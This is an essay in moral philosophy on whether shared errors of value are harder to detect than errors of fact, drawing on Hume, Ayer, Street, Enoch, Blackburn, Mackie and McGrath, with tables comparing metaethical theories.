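# Errors of fact and errors of value: how different are they to detect?

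## The claimed difference and the terms needed to test it

A factual claim is about how things are, were, will be or would have been. A value judgment is about what is good, bad, right, wrong or more important; moral judgments are one kind. On a common view, people sooner or later catch their factual mistakes because they can check them against the world, but can repeat the same mistakes of value indefinitely because they have nothing to check them against. This view matters for any practice in which someone has to evaluate the judges, from peer review to the use of AI systems to grade other AI systems.

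In a hypothetical town, all the free citizens believe that the water from the town pump is safe and that there is nothing wrong with keeping slaves. The water contains lead. A chemist could detect it by testing a sample. Even without a chemist, somebody might notice that the families who drink from the river have healthier children. This could take decades, and the town may blame bad air in the meantime, but the lead and its effects are there whatever anyone thinks of the pump.

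With slavery there is no sample to test. The slaves object, and they know more about slavery than anyone else in the town. But the citizens give a slave's objection little weight, and they could not give it more without revising part of the judgment in dispute. A visitor from a town without slaves would object too. The citizens could reply that he thinks so because of his upbringing, which may well be true, but the same reply applies equally to their own view.

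### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the common view goes like this:

1. Every factual claim has a ground truth, a correct answer that holds whether or not anyone can find it out.
2. People can consult that ground truth by looking, measuring or waiting.
3. A value judgment either has no ground truth or has one that nobody can consult.
4. When a whole group shares a mistake, it comes to light only if someone sets the group's answer against the ground truth.
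5. So shared factual errors come to light, and shared value errors do not.

People who argue this way usually leave out the premise about comparing the group's answer with the ground truth, though their conclusion depends on it. That premise is open to doubt, because a group may learn from contradictions among its own judgments that some of them must be wrong, without yet knowing which. The conclusion about facts is also too strong, because being able to consult the truth means only that people could correct a shared error, not that they will. The town with the lead, for example, may never call a chemist.

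If value judgments have no correct answers, none of them can be mistaken, so anyone who worries that his society has overlooked a moral error must think there is something for it to be wrong about. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made the same point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* about what he called a mistake of right: it "supposes a real right and wrong" that does not depend on the judgment itself. Theories of ethics differ over what makes a value judgment correct. Moral realists hold that it is moral facts independent of everyone's attitudes, while others look to something in the attitudes themselves. The person who fears undetected moral error needs some such standard to exist. He must also claim that nobody can check judgments against it, and that claim about access needs its own evidence.

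### Three questions in place of one

The argument treats three questions as one. Is there a correct answer? Can anyone find it? Is there an independent check on it that takes few enough resources to be practical and comes early enough to matter?

Some claims are true or false but can't be checked, and others can be checked only too late to help the people who relied on them. The number of sparrows in London at noon on 1 January 1800 was either odd or even, and nobody will ever know which. If an engineer certifies that a seal will last three hundred years, people can check the claim by waiting, but nobody who relied on the certificate will learn the result. Many forecasts have this problem to some degree.

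An independent check tests an answer without relying on the judgment being tested or on judges likely to share its mistakes. Suppose that each of five engineers has a 10% chance of misjudging the strength of a beam. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will be wrong together on about one beam in 100,000. If every mistake comes from the same misprinted table, all five will be wrong together on one beam in ten, so asking five engineers is no better than asking one. Mistakes that judges tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weak evidence of truth. Putting a weight on the beam is an independent check, because whether the beam holds doesn't depend on the table.

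Crossing the kind of claim with the availability of a usable check gives a grid of four cells.

| | A usable check exists | No usable check exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual claim** | This bridge bears 40 tonnes | Tiro, Cicero's secretary, ate bread at midday on a certain ordinary day in 60 BC |
| **Value judgment** | This drug is a good means of lowering blood pressure | Liberty outweighs equality in this case |

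To test the bridge, engineers drive lorries of known weight onto the deck, measure how far it sags, and check whether it springs back when the lorries leave. This takes a day or so. If everyone at the design firm was wrong about the grade of the steel, the measurements can reveal the mistake because they don't depend on the firm's assumptions.

Tiro's case is different. On the day in question he ate bread, something else or nothing, but no one can now check which. Historians know roughly what people in his position usually ate and could put a probability on bread, but that knowledge doesn't help them detect an unusual meal. If every historian who considers the question says he ate bread, and he actually ate cold lentils, they will never discover the error. This case is enough to refute the premise that people can always consult the ground truth of a factual claim. It doesn't refute the weaker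 premise that they can do so more often for factual claims than for value judgments.

For liberty and equality, suppose a city must decide whether parents may pay for places at better schools. The two sides may agree on how many parents would pay and what would happen to the children who stayed behind, but disagree about whether the parents' freedom matters more than the gap between the children. With nothing left to measure, they can look for inconsistencies in each other's views or bring in outsiders, though the outsiders would be using the same sort of judgment as the two sides. People who hold the common view assume that no better check is available, and they would put this case where the grid has it.

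### Means, ends and Hume's gap

Judging the blood-pressure drug looks like a counterexample to the common view, because it is a value judgment that can be checked very well. Researchers randomly give half the patients the drug and the rest a dummy pill, then compare their blood pressure after some weeks. If it falls by 10 points more in the group on the drug, the drug works, and the medical profession would have to reconsider even if it had unanimously thought the drug useless.

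But the judgment is a value judgment only relative to a goal that everyone involved already accepts. Once the goal is fixed, "good means of lowering blood pressure" is a causal claim in evaluative words, and amounts to little more than "lowers blood pressure better than the alternatives". Without that goal, people can't check the judgment this way. Suppose that the drug makes one patient in twenty dizzy, and that a patient considering it is 88 and afraid of falling. The trial shows how common the dizziness is, but no blood pressure reading shows how much dizziness a lower blood pressure is worth to her, or whether she ought to care about the extra year it might give her. So the drug example shows that people can check some judgments that use the word "good", but leaves open whether anyone can check a judgment about goals.

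Hume drew the line in nearly the same place. According to him, only two kinds of error can enter into our reasoning about actions. A man may think a distant fruit is delicious when it is disagreeable, or he may go the wrong way about reaching it. Both are mistakes of fact, for which he should be pitied rather than blamed, and he will discover both by reaching for the fruit and biting it. Hume held that passions and volitions themselves are neither true nor false, so reason has nothing to correct in them.

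At the end of the same discussion, Hume described what philosophers now call the is–ought gap. He noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is or is not the case, then switch without warning to statements about what ought or ought not to be. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, these writers should explain why it follows from statements that do not contain it. Philosophers now usually put the point more bluntly and say that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, "The pump water carries lead, and lead harms children" does not entail "the town ought to close the pump" without the added premise that the town ought not to harm its children.

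Some philosophers dispute this with examples. They argue that if a watch is grossly inaccurate and too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch, and that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. Everybody knows what watches are for, so the first example is like the blood-pressure drug and poses little threat to Hume. The promise is harder to answer. A defender of the gap has to say that "people ought to keep their promises" is a further moral premise, and the critic has to say that it is part of what "promise" means. It isn't obvious who is right.

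Even if value judgments don't follow logically from facts alone, this shows less than people often suppose. Predictions don't follow logically from past observations either, yet nobody infers that predictions lack a truth value or that false ones go unnoticed, since later events show whether they were right. For the common view to hold, there would have to be nothing that could settle value judgments, and logic alone does not establish that.

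Hume also made a stronger claim than the gap. He wrote that however you examine a wilful murder, you will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and you won't find the vice until you look inside yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. This is a theory of what moral judgments are about, and a reader can accept the gap without accepting the theory.

### From "nobody can check it" to "neither true nor false"

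Two centuries later the English philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that where a claim cannot be checked, there is nothing to check. He had recently spent some months in Vienna with the logical positivists, who modeled all serious inquiry on scientific testing, and his book made their verification principle famous in English. Under this principle, a sentence makes a factual claim, for a given person, only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false. Tautologies, which for Ayer included all of logic and mathematics, are exempt. Any other sentence on which no observation bears is neither true nor false but "literally senseless".

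He asked only whether any observation would be relevant to a claim, even if no one could yet make that observation. No rocket of the 1930s could take him round the moon, but he counted "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon" as meaningful because he knew what he would look for there. (A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, so a claim can move from one column of the grid to the other.) He did not require proof either, since no finite series of observations establishes for certain that arsenic is poisonous, and claims about the remote past never become more than highly probable.

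Ayer argued that value judgments fail even that test. He first ruled out the idea that they are really statements about observable facts. "Right" cannot mean "generally approved of", because someone can say without contradicting himself that some generally approved actions are not right, and it cannot mean "productive of the greatest happiness" for the same reason. He also rejected the idea that people perceive value by a special intuition, because intuitions conflict and he saw no criterion for deciding between them. He concluded that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, so the sentence can no more be verified than a cry of pain. It is as if the speaker had written "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks of a shape that conveys disapproval.

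Lost facts about the past are counterexamples to the simplest form of this inference. Nobody can find out what Tiro ate, but there is still a truth about it. Ayer replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, that the meaning of a statement about the past may include the evidence one would have if one could transport oneself to that time. The claim about Tiro then passes, since a person in the room would see the bread. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a claim can be true even when no living person can check it. The narrower contrast that remains is that everyone knows what a witness to the meal would look for, while there is no comparable agreement on what a witness to the greater importance of liberty would look for.

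That contrast would still be fatal to value judgments if the verification principle were sound. The encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle* lists several standing questions about the principle, including whether it is itself either a tautology or open to empirical test. It does not look like a tautology, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it, so it seems to be senseless by its own standard. Its defenders replied that it was a definition, a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". This reply rescues the principle but removes most of its force, because somebody who thinks that slavery is really wrong can reject the proposal.

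Ayer also never managed to state the principle so that it drew the line where he wanted it. In his first version a sentence counts as verifiable if, together with other premises, it yields an observation statement that those premises do not yield alone. But take any sentence P and add the premise "if P, then the litmus paper is red". Together they yield "the litmus paper is red", which the added premise does not yield by itself, so every sentence passes. In the second edition he restricted which premises one may add. The logician Alonzo Church got round the restriction in 1949. Let O1, O2 and O3 be observation statements with no logical connection between them, let S be any sentence at all, and consider the compound

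(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S).

Together with O1, the compound entails O3, because O1 makes its left half false. The compound is therefore verifiable and can be used as a premise. Together with S, which can be "stealing is wrong", it entails O2, because S makes its right half false. S therefore counts as verifiable too, since it helped to yield an observation statement. (If the compound entails O2 without S, a similar argument shows that not-S counts as verifiable.)

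The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, despite these failures, Ayer still believed that evidence and meaning were closely connected. His question, "what observations would bear on this?", is still a good one to ask about any claim, though the answer shows whether people can check the claim, not whether it is true.

Ayer's account of why people give up factual beliefs has also lasted better than the principle. He pointed out that no observation forces anyone to abandon a hypothesis, because one can always blame the conditions of the experiment or say that the observer was hallucinating. People revise their beliefs because they need successful predictions to satisfy even their simplest desires, including the desire to survive, and they expect a set of beliefs that has failed once to fail again. If that is right, factual errors are exposed partly by the harm that comes from acting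 on them. An error about the bridge would do serious harm, while an error about Tiro's lunch would do none. In the town with the pump, the people who trusted the water were among those it poisoned, whereas the citizens who approved of slavery could go on approving of it without any of their predictions failing, and the harm fell on the slaves.

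## What a mistaken value judgment would be under different theories of ethics

If the citizens in the town with the pump were wrong about slavery, theories of ethics differ on what their mistake was. The choice of theory affects how many people could be wrong at once and how anyone would find out.

### Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists hold that slavery would be wrong even if every citizen and every slave approved of it and went on approving after any amount of thought. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism so that such facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval and considered judgments. A slaveholder's attitudes can still be part of what makes him cruel, but for realists the badness of being cruel doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

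Most philosophers who answered a recent survey question on moral realism favoured the view, which holds that moral judgments have a ground truth. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that they invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Of those who answered the question on moral realism, 62.1% accepted it or leaned towards it, 26.1% preferred anti-realism and 11.8% gave some other answer. Realism's popularity is weak evidence that it is true, since philosophers read the same books and teach one another's students, and Bourget and Chalmers say it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

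Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. The philosopher David Enoch defends what he calls robust realism. *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* defines this as the view that there are perfectly objective moral truths that are irreducibly normative. A truth is irreducibly normative if nobody could restate it in terms of psychology, biology or any other science. Enoch does not claim that every moral question has such a truth as its answer.

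If robust realism is true, the whole human race could be wrong about slavery and stay wrong forever. It is also hard to see how anyone could detect the mistake, because on non-natural views like this one, as Street describes them, evaluative facts play no part in causal explanations. A chemist can find lead in children's blood, but the wrongness of slavery would leave no such trace. Robust realism implies that there is a right answer but adds no new way to find it. Robust realists can still argue about cases and look for contradictions, as everyone does, but these methods test value judgments against other value judgments.

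Naturalist realists hold that moral facts cause things. The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes these things tend to support one another. People can study that cluster much as they study nutrition. On this view, a town that approves of slavery is like a town with a false theory of disease. Everyone in it can be mistaken, and evidence about how the slaves live bears directly on whether slavery is wrong.

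But this has the same difficulty as the blood-pressure drug example. Once people agree that goodness consists in meeting human needs, they can investigate what meets them. A citizen who says that the slaves' needs don't count, or that honour matters more than needs, may know exactly how the slaves live. He rejects Boyd's account of goodness, and observing the slaves' lives won't refute him. Boyd thought that "good" refers to whatever has in fact regulated people's use of the word, just as "water" referred to H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. If so, the citizen may be wrong about what his own word refers to. But if something else has regulated the use of "good" in his town, it seems to follow that he and Boyd are talking about different things, and neither has shown the other to be mistaken.

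Peter Railton, another American naturalist, began with what is good for a single person. In Street's rough summary, a person's non-moral good is whatever she would want herself to want if she had full information. If a fully informed Ann would want to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. It would stop being part of her good if her attitudes changed so that, even with full information, she would no longer want to want it. Street therefore classes this account as anti-realist, although Railton published his theory under the title "Moral Realism". Some of the 62% may be realists in his sense but not in hers. Railton judged moral rightness from a standpoint that counts everyone's interests equally, and he thought that discontent among people whose interests a society neglects tends to push its norms toward that standpoint.

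### Facts about what people would value

If what is good for Ann depends on what she would want, then what is good for her is a factual question about Ann. Several theories treat value in general this way, so that truths about value are facts about people, which may make them easier to discover.

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all at once, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. A value judgment is mistaken if it conflicts with how such an observer would react. Everyone in the town could be mistaken, since nobody in it comes close to being an ideal observer, and the slaveholders have an obvious stake in the outcome. On this theory, the citizens might expose the error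 by learning more about how the slaves live, trying to imagine it in detail, and checking whether approval of slavery is weaker among those who don't profit from it.

David Lewis offered a similar theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't desires them without valuing them. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a life of leisure that rests on slave labour is a value, the citizens would have to imagine it thoroughly, including the parts they prefer not to think about, and notice whether they still wanted to want it. They could do this badly without realising it. Because Lewis defines value by what "we" would value, if the people of two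 towns would still value different things after perfect acquaintance, there may be no single right answer for either town to have missed.

Constructivists derive the standard for value judgments from a person's own judgments. In an example Street gives, somebody has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has it would be among her judgments in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgments until they fitted one another and the non-moral facts. She can therefore have a reason without thinking she has it. All the citizens could be wrong about slavery if they had all overlooked the same conflict among their beliefs. Suppose they also believe that nobody who has done no harm deserves to be in chains, and admit that the slaves have done no harm. Anyone who compares these beliefs with their acceptance of slavery can see that they can't consistently keep them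 all. But a citizen might give up the belief about chains instead of the acceptance of slavery. A slaveholder who had resolved every such conflict in this way, and whose views were now fully consistent and well informed, would be making no mistake by this standard.

Under relativism, whether a value judgment is mistaken depends on the norms of a group. In the crudest version, "right" means "generally approved of here", one of the definitions that Ayer rejected. A town that generally approves of slavery then can't be wrong about it, and a survey of the town could show that a citizen who calls slavery wrong is mistaken. More careful relativists say that a judgment is mistaken if it doesn't follow from the group's basic norms together with the facts. The town could then be wrong about slavery if its norms forbid cruelty and its citizens have false beliefs about what the slaves suffer, but it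 couldn't be wrong about the basic norms.

Ideal-response theories, constructivism and the more careful kind of relativism can all explain how a whole town might be mistaken. They also make the mistake a matter of human psychology and logic, so people can gather some evidence about it. That evidence may not be good enough, because it is hard to test what people would value in conditions that nobody has been in. Under these theories, however, some of the errors people fear most don't count as errors. Someone who worries that humanity might be deeply and consistently wrong usually means something worse than a failure to think its own values through.

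### Expressivism and errors that survive every improvement

Expressivists agree with Ayer that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts, but they needn't accept his view that such judgments are neither true nor false. The English philosopher Simon Blackburn calls his version quasi-realism. In the interview *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002), he described moralizing as a practical activity of expressing attitudes and putting pressure on plans and conduct, though people talk as if there were a moral reality. He set out to explain and justify that way of talking.

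A man who says "I disapprove of slavery" reports his own attitude, but on Blackburn's view, a man who says "Slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval without making a claim about himself. An expressivist can therefore condemn the whole town without first asking what it approves of. He can even say that slavery would be wrong if everyone in the world approved of it, because his disapproval extends to slavery in that imagined world. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) explains that quasi-realists treat such remarks as ordinary moral judgments about when something would be wrong.

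Expressivists have a harder time making sense of their own errors. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, describes the problem this way. If I think eating meat is wrong, I can call those who agree with me correct and those who disagree incorrect. But this gives me no way to understand the thought that I might be wrong. Adding that "it is true that eating meat is wrong" means the same as "eating meat is wrong" doesn't help, because it only lets me restate my opinion.

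Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people sometimes lack them and hold bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose himself exempt. When he worries that he may be mistaken about something, he is worrying that improving in these respects would change his mind. To find out, he examines some of his opinions while relying on others.

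In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), the American philosopher Andy Egan replied that this account can't cover one kind of error. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead him to abandon it. Imagine a slaveholder whose belief in slavery is stable. He has read the slaves' testimony, he is perfectly consistent, and by becoming more sensitive he means becoming more sensitive to the dignity of masters. Blackburn can say that this man is mistaken, because Blackburn doesn't share his idea of improvement. But suppose that Blackburn's own belief that slavery is wrong is also stable. On his account, to worry that it is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would lead him to abandon it, and by definition none would. So each quasi-realist has to conclude that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but he can't,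 and Egan concluded that this makes the quasi-realist unpardonably smug after all.

In his 2009 reply, Blackburn accused Egan of using "improving change" in two senses. A stable belief survives every change that the believer would regard as an improvement, but it may not survive every change that would actually be one, because the believer's idea of improvement may be defective. So Blackburn can call his belief stable and still fear that it is wrong.

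Ridge thinks this reply correctly identifies a gap in Egan's argument but is incomplete. Quasi-realists have promised to explain what people are doing when they say things that sound realist, and Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind a person is in when he thinks "I might be fundamentally mistaken". Ridge proposes that "might" concerns what acceptable standards for forming beliefs would permit on the available evidence. Roughly, a person can then expect that no improvement would shake his belief and still admit that his evidence does not rule out the opposite. Gamester finds the earlier replies, including Ridge's, inadequate. He argues that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most basic level, it is indeterminate which is correct. This treats the speaker and his opponent alike. It also means that an expressivist who wants to say that the consistent slaveholder is definitely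 wrong has to show that the slaveholder's outlook is unreasonable.

The exchange matters for what it means to be wrong, but much less for whether anyone could find out. A realist can say that her stable belief might be false and mean it literally. But no information, argument or act of imagination that she would recognise as an improvement would lead her to drop the belief, so she is no more likely than Blackburn to discover the error. If it were false, someone with different standards might think so, but she would regard that person's standards as worse than hers.

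### If nothing is right or wrong

J. L. Mackie thought that Ayer and his successors had misdescribed ordinary moral talk. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that people who say "Slavery is wrong" mean to state an objective fact, one that by itself gives everyone a reason to act. He held that no such facts exist, so every claim of this kind is false. Wolfgang Schwarz quotes a passage in which David Lewis describes a similar error, that of believing in properties that we can detect and that, once we detect them in a thing, inevitably produce an attitude for or against it.

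If Mackie's error theory is right, everyone who makes moral claims makes the same mistake, which is to assume that objective values exist. People can detect this mistake through philosophical argument. Mackie argued that the differences between societies' moral codes suggest that the codes come from ways of life rather than from perception of a common set of facts. He also argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe and that people would need a special faculty to perceive them.

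Error theory doesn't help someone decide whether his society is wrong about slavery. According to the theory, the abolitionist's "Slavery is wrong" and the slaveholder's "Abolition is wrong" are both false, because there are no moral facts. Mackie still had moral preferences and spent much of his book on what a sensible morality would contain, but he couldn't say that one code matched the moral facts better than another.

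### One cause behind everyone's judgments

Realism is the theory that gives the clearest sense to the fear that everybody might be wrong. Street's paper turns that fear into an argument against it:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of human value judgments.
2. If realism is true, there are value truths that don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes.
3. Either the influence of natural selection had some relation to those truths or it had none.
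4. If it had none, most of our value judgments are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. Reflection can't put this right, because people can test value judgments only with the help of other value judgments.
6. If it had some relation, selection must have favoured those of our ancestors who could grasp value truths.
7. As a scientific hypothesis, this does worse than a rival that doesn't mention value truths at all.
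8. So realists must accept either a far-reaching scepticism about values or a bad scientific explanation.

To support the premise about natural selection, Street points to judgments found across times and cultures. People think that their own survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. Almost nobody thinks that they owe more to strangers than to their children, or that generous people deserve punishment. Creatures who held these rare views would have left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees, which can't state principles, also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that selection worked on crude tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies later influenced what people believed. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits the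 belief "one ought to help those who help you". If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that they should kill another male's offspring, and human morality would probably look different. She calls the evolutionary story speculative and makes her argument conditional on its outline being right.

If natural selection had no relation to the truth, Street says, trusting it is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People have reflected on their values for thousands of years, but this doesn't provide an independent check, because reflection relies on value judgments with the same origins as those it examines. A person who reflects on slavery, for example, has to rely on some judgment about suffering, fairness or desert. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

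Selection might instead have favoured people who saw value truths correctly, just as it favoured people who saw predators correctly. Street finds it simpler to suppose that selection favoured value judgments that led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgments were true. People who judged that they should care for their children, for example, tended to care for them and so had more surviving children. It is also much clearer how failing to notice a fire would get a creature killed than how failing to notice an irreducibly normative truth would. Street's hypothesis also easily explains people's deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, since those who favoured their own group would mostly have helped relatives and people likely to return the favour. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't say that it evolved because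 people who had it saw value truths correctly.

The argument is that people's errors about value are correlated. If one evolutionary process inclined people from forty cultures to say that parents should put their own children first, their judgments are no more independent than those of the five engineers who used the same misprinted table. Similarly, a universal tendency to discount outsiders could have led many unconnected societies to accept slavery, and a traveller who accepted it too would have found his opinion shared in each one.

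But agreement can be good evidence even when it has a common cause. Human eyesight also came from a single evolutionary process, and when forty people say there is a boulder in the road, there almost certainly is one. The difference, as Sinclair notes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, is that our ability to judge where boulders are plausibly evolved in part because it tracked where they were. So the charge of correlated error depends on Street's premise that moral judgment did not evolve by tracking moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, disputes that premise, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking relation are all flawed. Even if Street is right, she has shown only that agreement is poor evidence for the shared judgments, not that those judgments are false. Sinclair discusses an example from the philosopher Richard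 Joyce, in which a man discovers that somebody once slipped him a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The man's belief is true, but he has no good reason to trust it until he has looked at other evidence.

Naturalist realists might hope to escape Street's argument, since natural facts can affect survival. Street replies that the problem remains, because people decide which natural facts are the good ones using the values that evolution gave them. A common objection, recorded in the Harvard course notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers find much harder to give up.

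Attitude-dependent theories avoid the dilemma, because the process that shaped people's judgments also shaped what makes them true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that history has led a whole country to the wrong table manners, since what counts as good manners there would have changed along with people's attitudes. In Street's constructivism, then, the tendency to discount outsiders is an error only if it conflicts with other things people value on reflection.

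### The third-factor reply

In answering the dilemma, Enoch accepts that moral truths don't cause moral beliefs and that moral beliefs don't create moral truths. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he says realists have to explain why the beliefs and the truths match, and he attributes the match to a third factor that accounts for both. On his account, survival is at least somewhat good, and natural selection favoured creatures whose value judgments led them to do what helped them survive. Those judgments therefore tended to point towards something that really is good, without anybody having perceived its goodness. People may start out only roughly right, but that gives them a sound basis for reflection, so Street's claim that the tools of reflection are contaminated no longer holds.

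Critics reply that the explanation assumes what it needs to show. "Survival is good" is a value judgment, and natural selection would have produced that sort of judgment whether or not it was true. Relying on it here is like defending the misprinted table with a figure taken from the table. If creatures had evolved to care only for their colony and to regard their own survival as worthless, their philosophers could argue in the same way that selection had steered them towards the good of the colony, which really is good.

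Defenders of Enoch's argument can fairly answer that nobody can vindicate a faculty without using it. People check their eyesight, for example, by looking at things. But an eye test can reveal bad eyesight even though people have to use their eyes to take it. It is hard to see how anyone could use Enoch's argument to discover that their basic values were bad, because its premise comes from those same values.

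Sinclair defends a more limited use of moral assumptions. Suppose I judge Jones's act of torture wrong because it causes agony that the victim doesn't want, and that this is also what makes it wrong. Then if the act weren't wrong, it wouldn't cause that agony, and I wouldn't judge it wrong. My judgment tracks the moral truth even though an evolutionary explanation of it doesn't refer to moral truth. Sinclair admits that this is somewhat unsettling, since it assumes both that torture is wrong and what makes it wrong. But whoever argues that moral judgments are unjustified has the burden of proof, so one possible case in which a judgment has an evolutionary explanation and still tracks the truth is enough to defeat the argument.

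That seems right as a defence against somebody who claims to have proved that moral judgments are unjustified, but it doesn't provide an independent check on those judgments. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality*, argues that one version of the third-factor reply works only on an externalist view, which roughly holds that whether a belief is undermined can depend on facts the believer has no access to. On that view, a realist whose values are in fact correct may be entitled to keep them. She still can't tell whether she is in that position or in the same position as the colony's philosophers.

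| Theory | What makes a value judgment mistaken? | Could everyone share the mistake? | What could reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-natural realism** (Enoch) | It doesn't match a moral fact that is independent of all attitudes | Yes, and permanently | Argument and contradictions among value judgments, since the facts themselves have no observable effects |
| **Naturalist realism** (Boyd, Railton) | It doesn't match a natural fact, such as what meets human needs | Yes | Ordinary investigation, once people agree which natural facts matter |
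| **Ideal-response theories** (Firth, Lewis) | It conflicts with what people would approve of or value under ideal conditions | Yes, since nobody is in those conditions | Better information, fuller imagination and, for Firth, having no stake in the answer |
| **Constructivism** (Street) | It wouldn't survive in the judge's own reflective equilibrium | Yes, if everyone has overlooked a conflict in their own views | Conflict with the judge's other judgments or with the facts |
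| **Relativism** | It departs from the group's norms | Yes about what the norms imply, no about the basic norms | Study of the norms and of the facts they apply to |
| **Expressivism** (Blackburn) | Roughly, an improvement in information, sensitivity or coherence would remove it | Yes, though philosophers dispute whether a speaker can think this of his own stable beliefs | Making the improvement and seeing whether the judgment survives |
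| **Error theory** (Mackie) | It claims an objective value, and there are none | Yes, everyone who makes moral claims shares it | Philosophical argument, which counts equally against slaveholder and abolitionist |

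## Whether moral judgment can be checked independently

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and a record of a few hundred forecasts shows how good she is. Nobody could keep such a record for a priest or a hospital ethicist. If a priest tells a widow that she has no duty to forgive her brother, and she doesn't forgive him, nothing that happens the next day shows whether the priest was right.

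### The missing track record

The American philosopher Sarah McGrath turned this sort of contrast into an argument against moral realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets the argument out in steps:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, there should be nothing suspicious about deferring to them.
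3. Deferring to a supposed moral expert does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

The opening premise rests on the idea that if some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, as with geography. Nobody minds if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geographer told him. But suppose John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him. Most people feel that John should have thought about it himself.

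McGrath restricted the puzzle to what she called pure moral deference. John may reasonably ask Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, because that is a factual question. He may also ask her to grade an essay by a student who has annoyed him, because his annoyance might affect the mark. Deference is suspicious when Stephanie knows no more of the facts than he does and is no less biased. For example, if John slaps a colleague at a seminar, it is a poor defence to say that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible there.

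McGrath did not claim to have refuted realism, and the puzzle has a fairly natural answer: even if moral experts existed, moral deference would look odd if nobody could tell who they were. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a similar explanation, that people are suspicious of anyone who defers to somebody in no better position than himself, whatever the subject. So the puzzle depends on whether people can identify moral experts. McGrath had argued in 2008 that at present they can't. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her reason, that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who gets moral questions right. She added that moral philosophers, who examine these questions more thoroughly than anyone, haven't reached agreement.

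Michael Cholbi, another American philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 without taking a side on whether moral experts exist. He called the difficulty the credentials problem:

1. To make use of a moral expert, a person has to tell real experts from people who merely claim to be experts.
2. To do that, she has to judge whether their advice about complex moral situations is correct.
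3. A moral expert can judge this, but she has no need of the advice.
4. A non-expert needs the advice, but she doesn't know enough to judge it.
5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

The premise that a non-expert can check an expert only by judging the advice itself is false of experts in general. A patient who can't judge whether her surgeon chose the right operation can still tell whether she can walk afterwards. The premise is plausible for morality only if moral advice has no results that a non-expert could recognise as good or bad, which is the point in dispute.

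Cholbi's argument also leaves out people who can answer easy moral questions but not hard ones, and nearly everyone is like this. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) himself says that basic moral knowledge is widely distributed and that few people are unaware of the presumption against deceiving or injuring others. Someone with that knowledge could test an adviser on easy questions and, if he did well, trust him with hard ones. A weak chess player can recognise a stronger one in the same way. This works if people can correctly answer the questions they consider easy. The citizens of the town with the pump would have considered "May a man keep slaves?" an easy question and rejected any adviser who answered it correctly.

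### Whether anyone needs an independent check

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that McGrath sets too high a standard for identifying experts. McGrath suggested that people identify experts by asking them controversial questions and seeing whether they answer correctly. But nobody chooses a doctor by asking her for the cure for cancer, and a question wouldn't be controversial if people could look up who was right.

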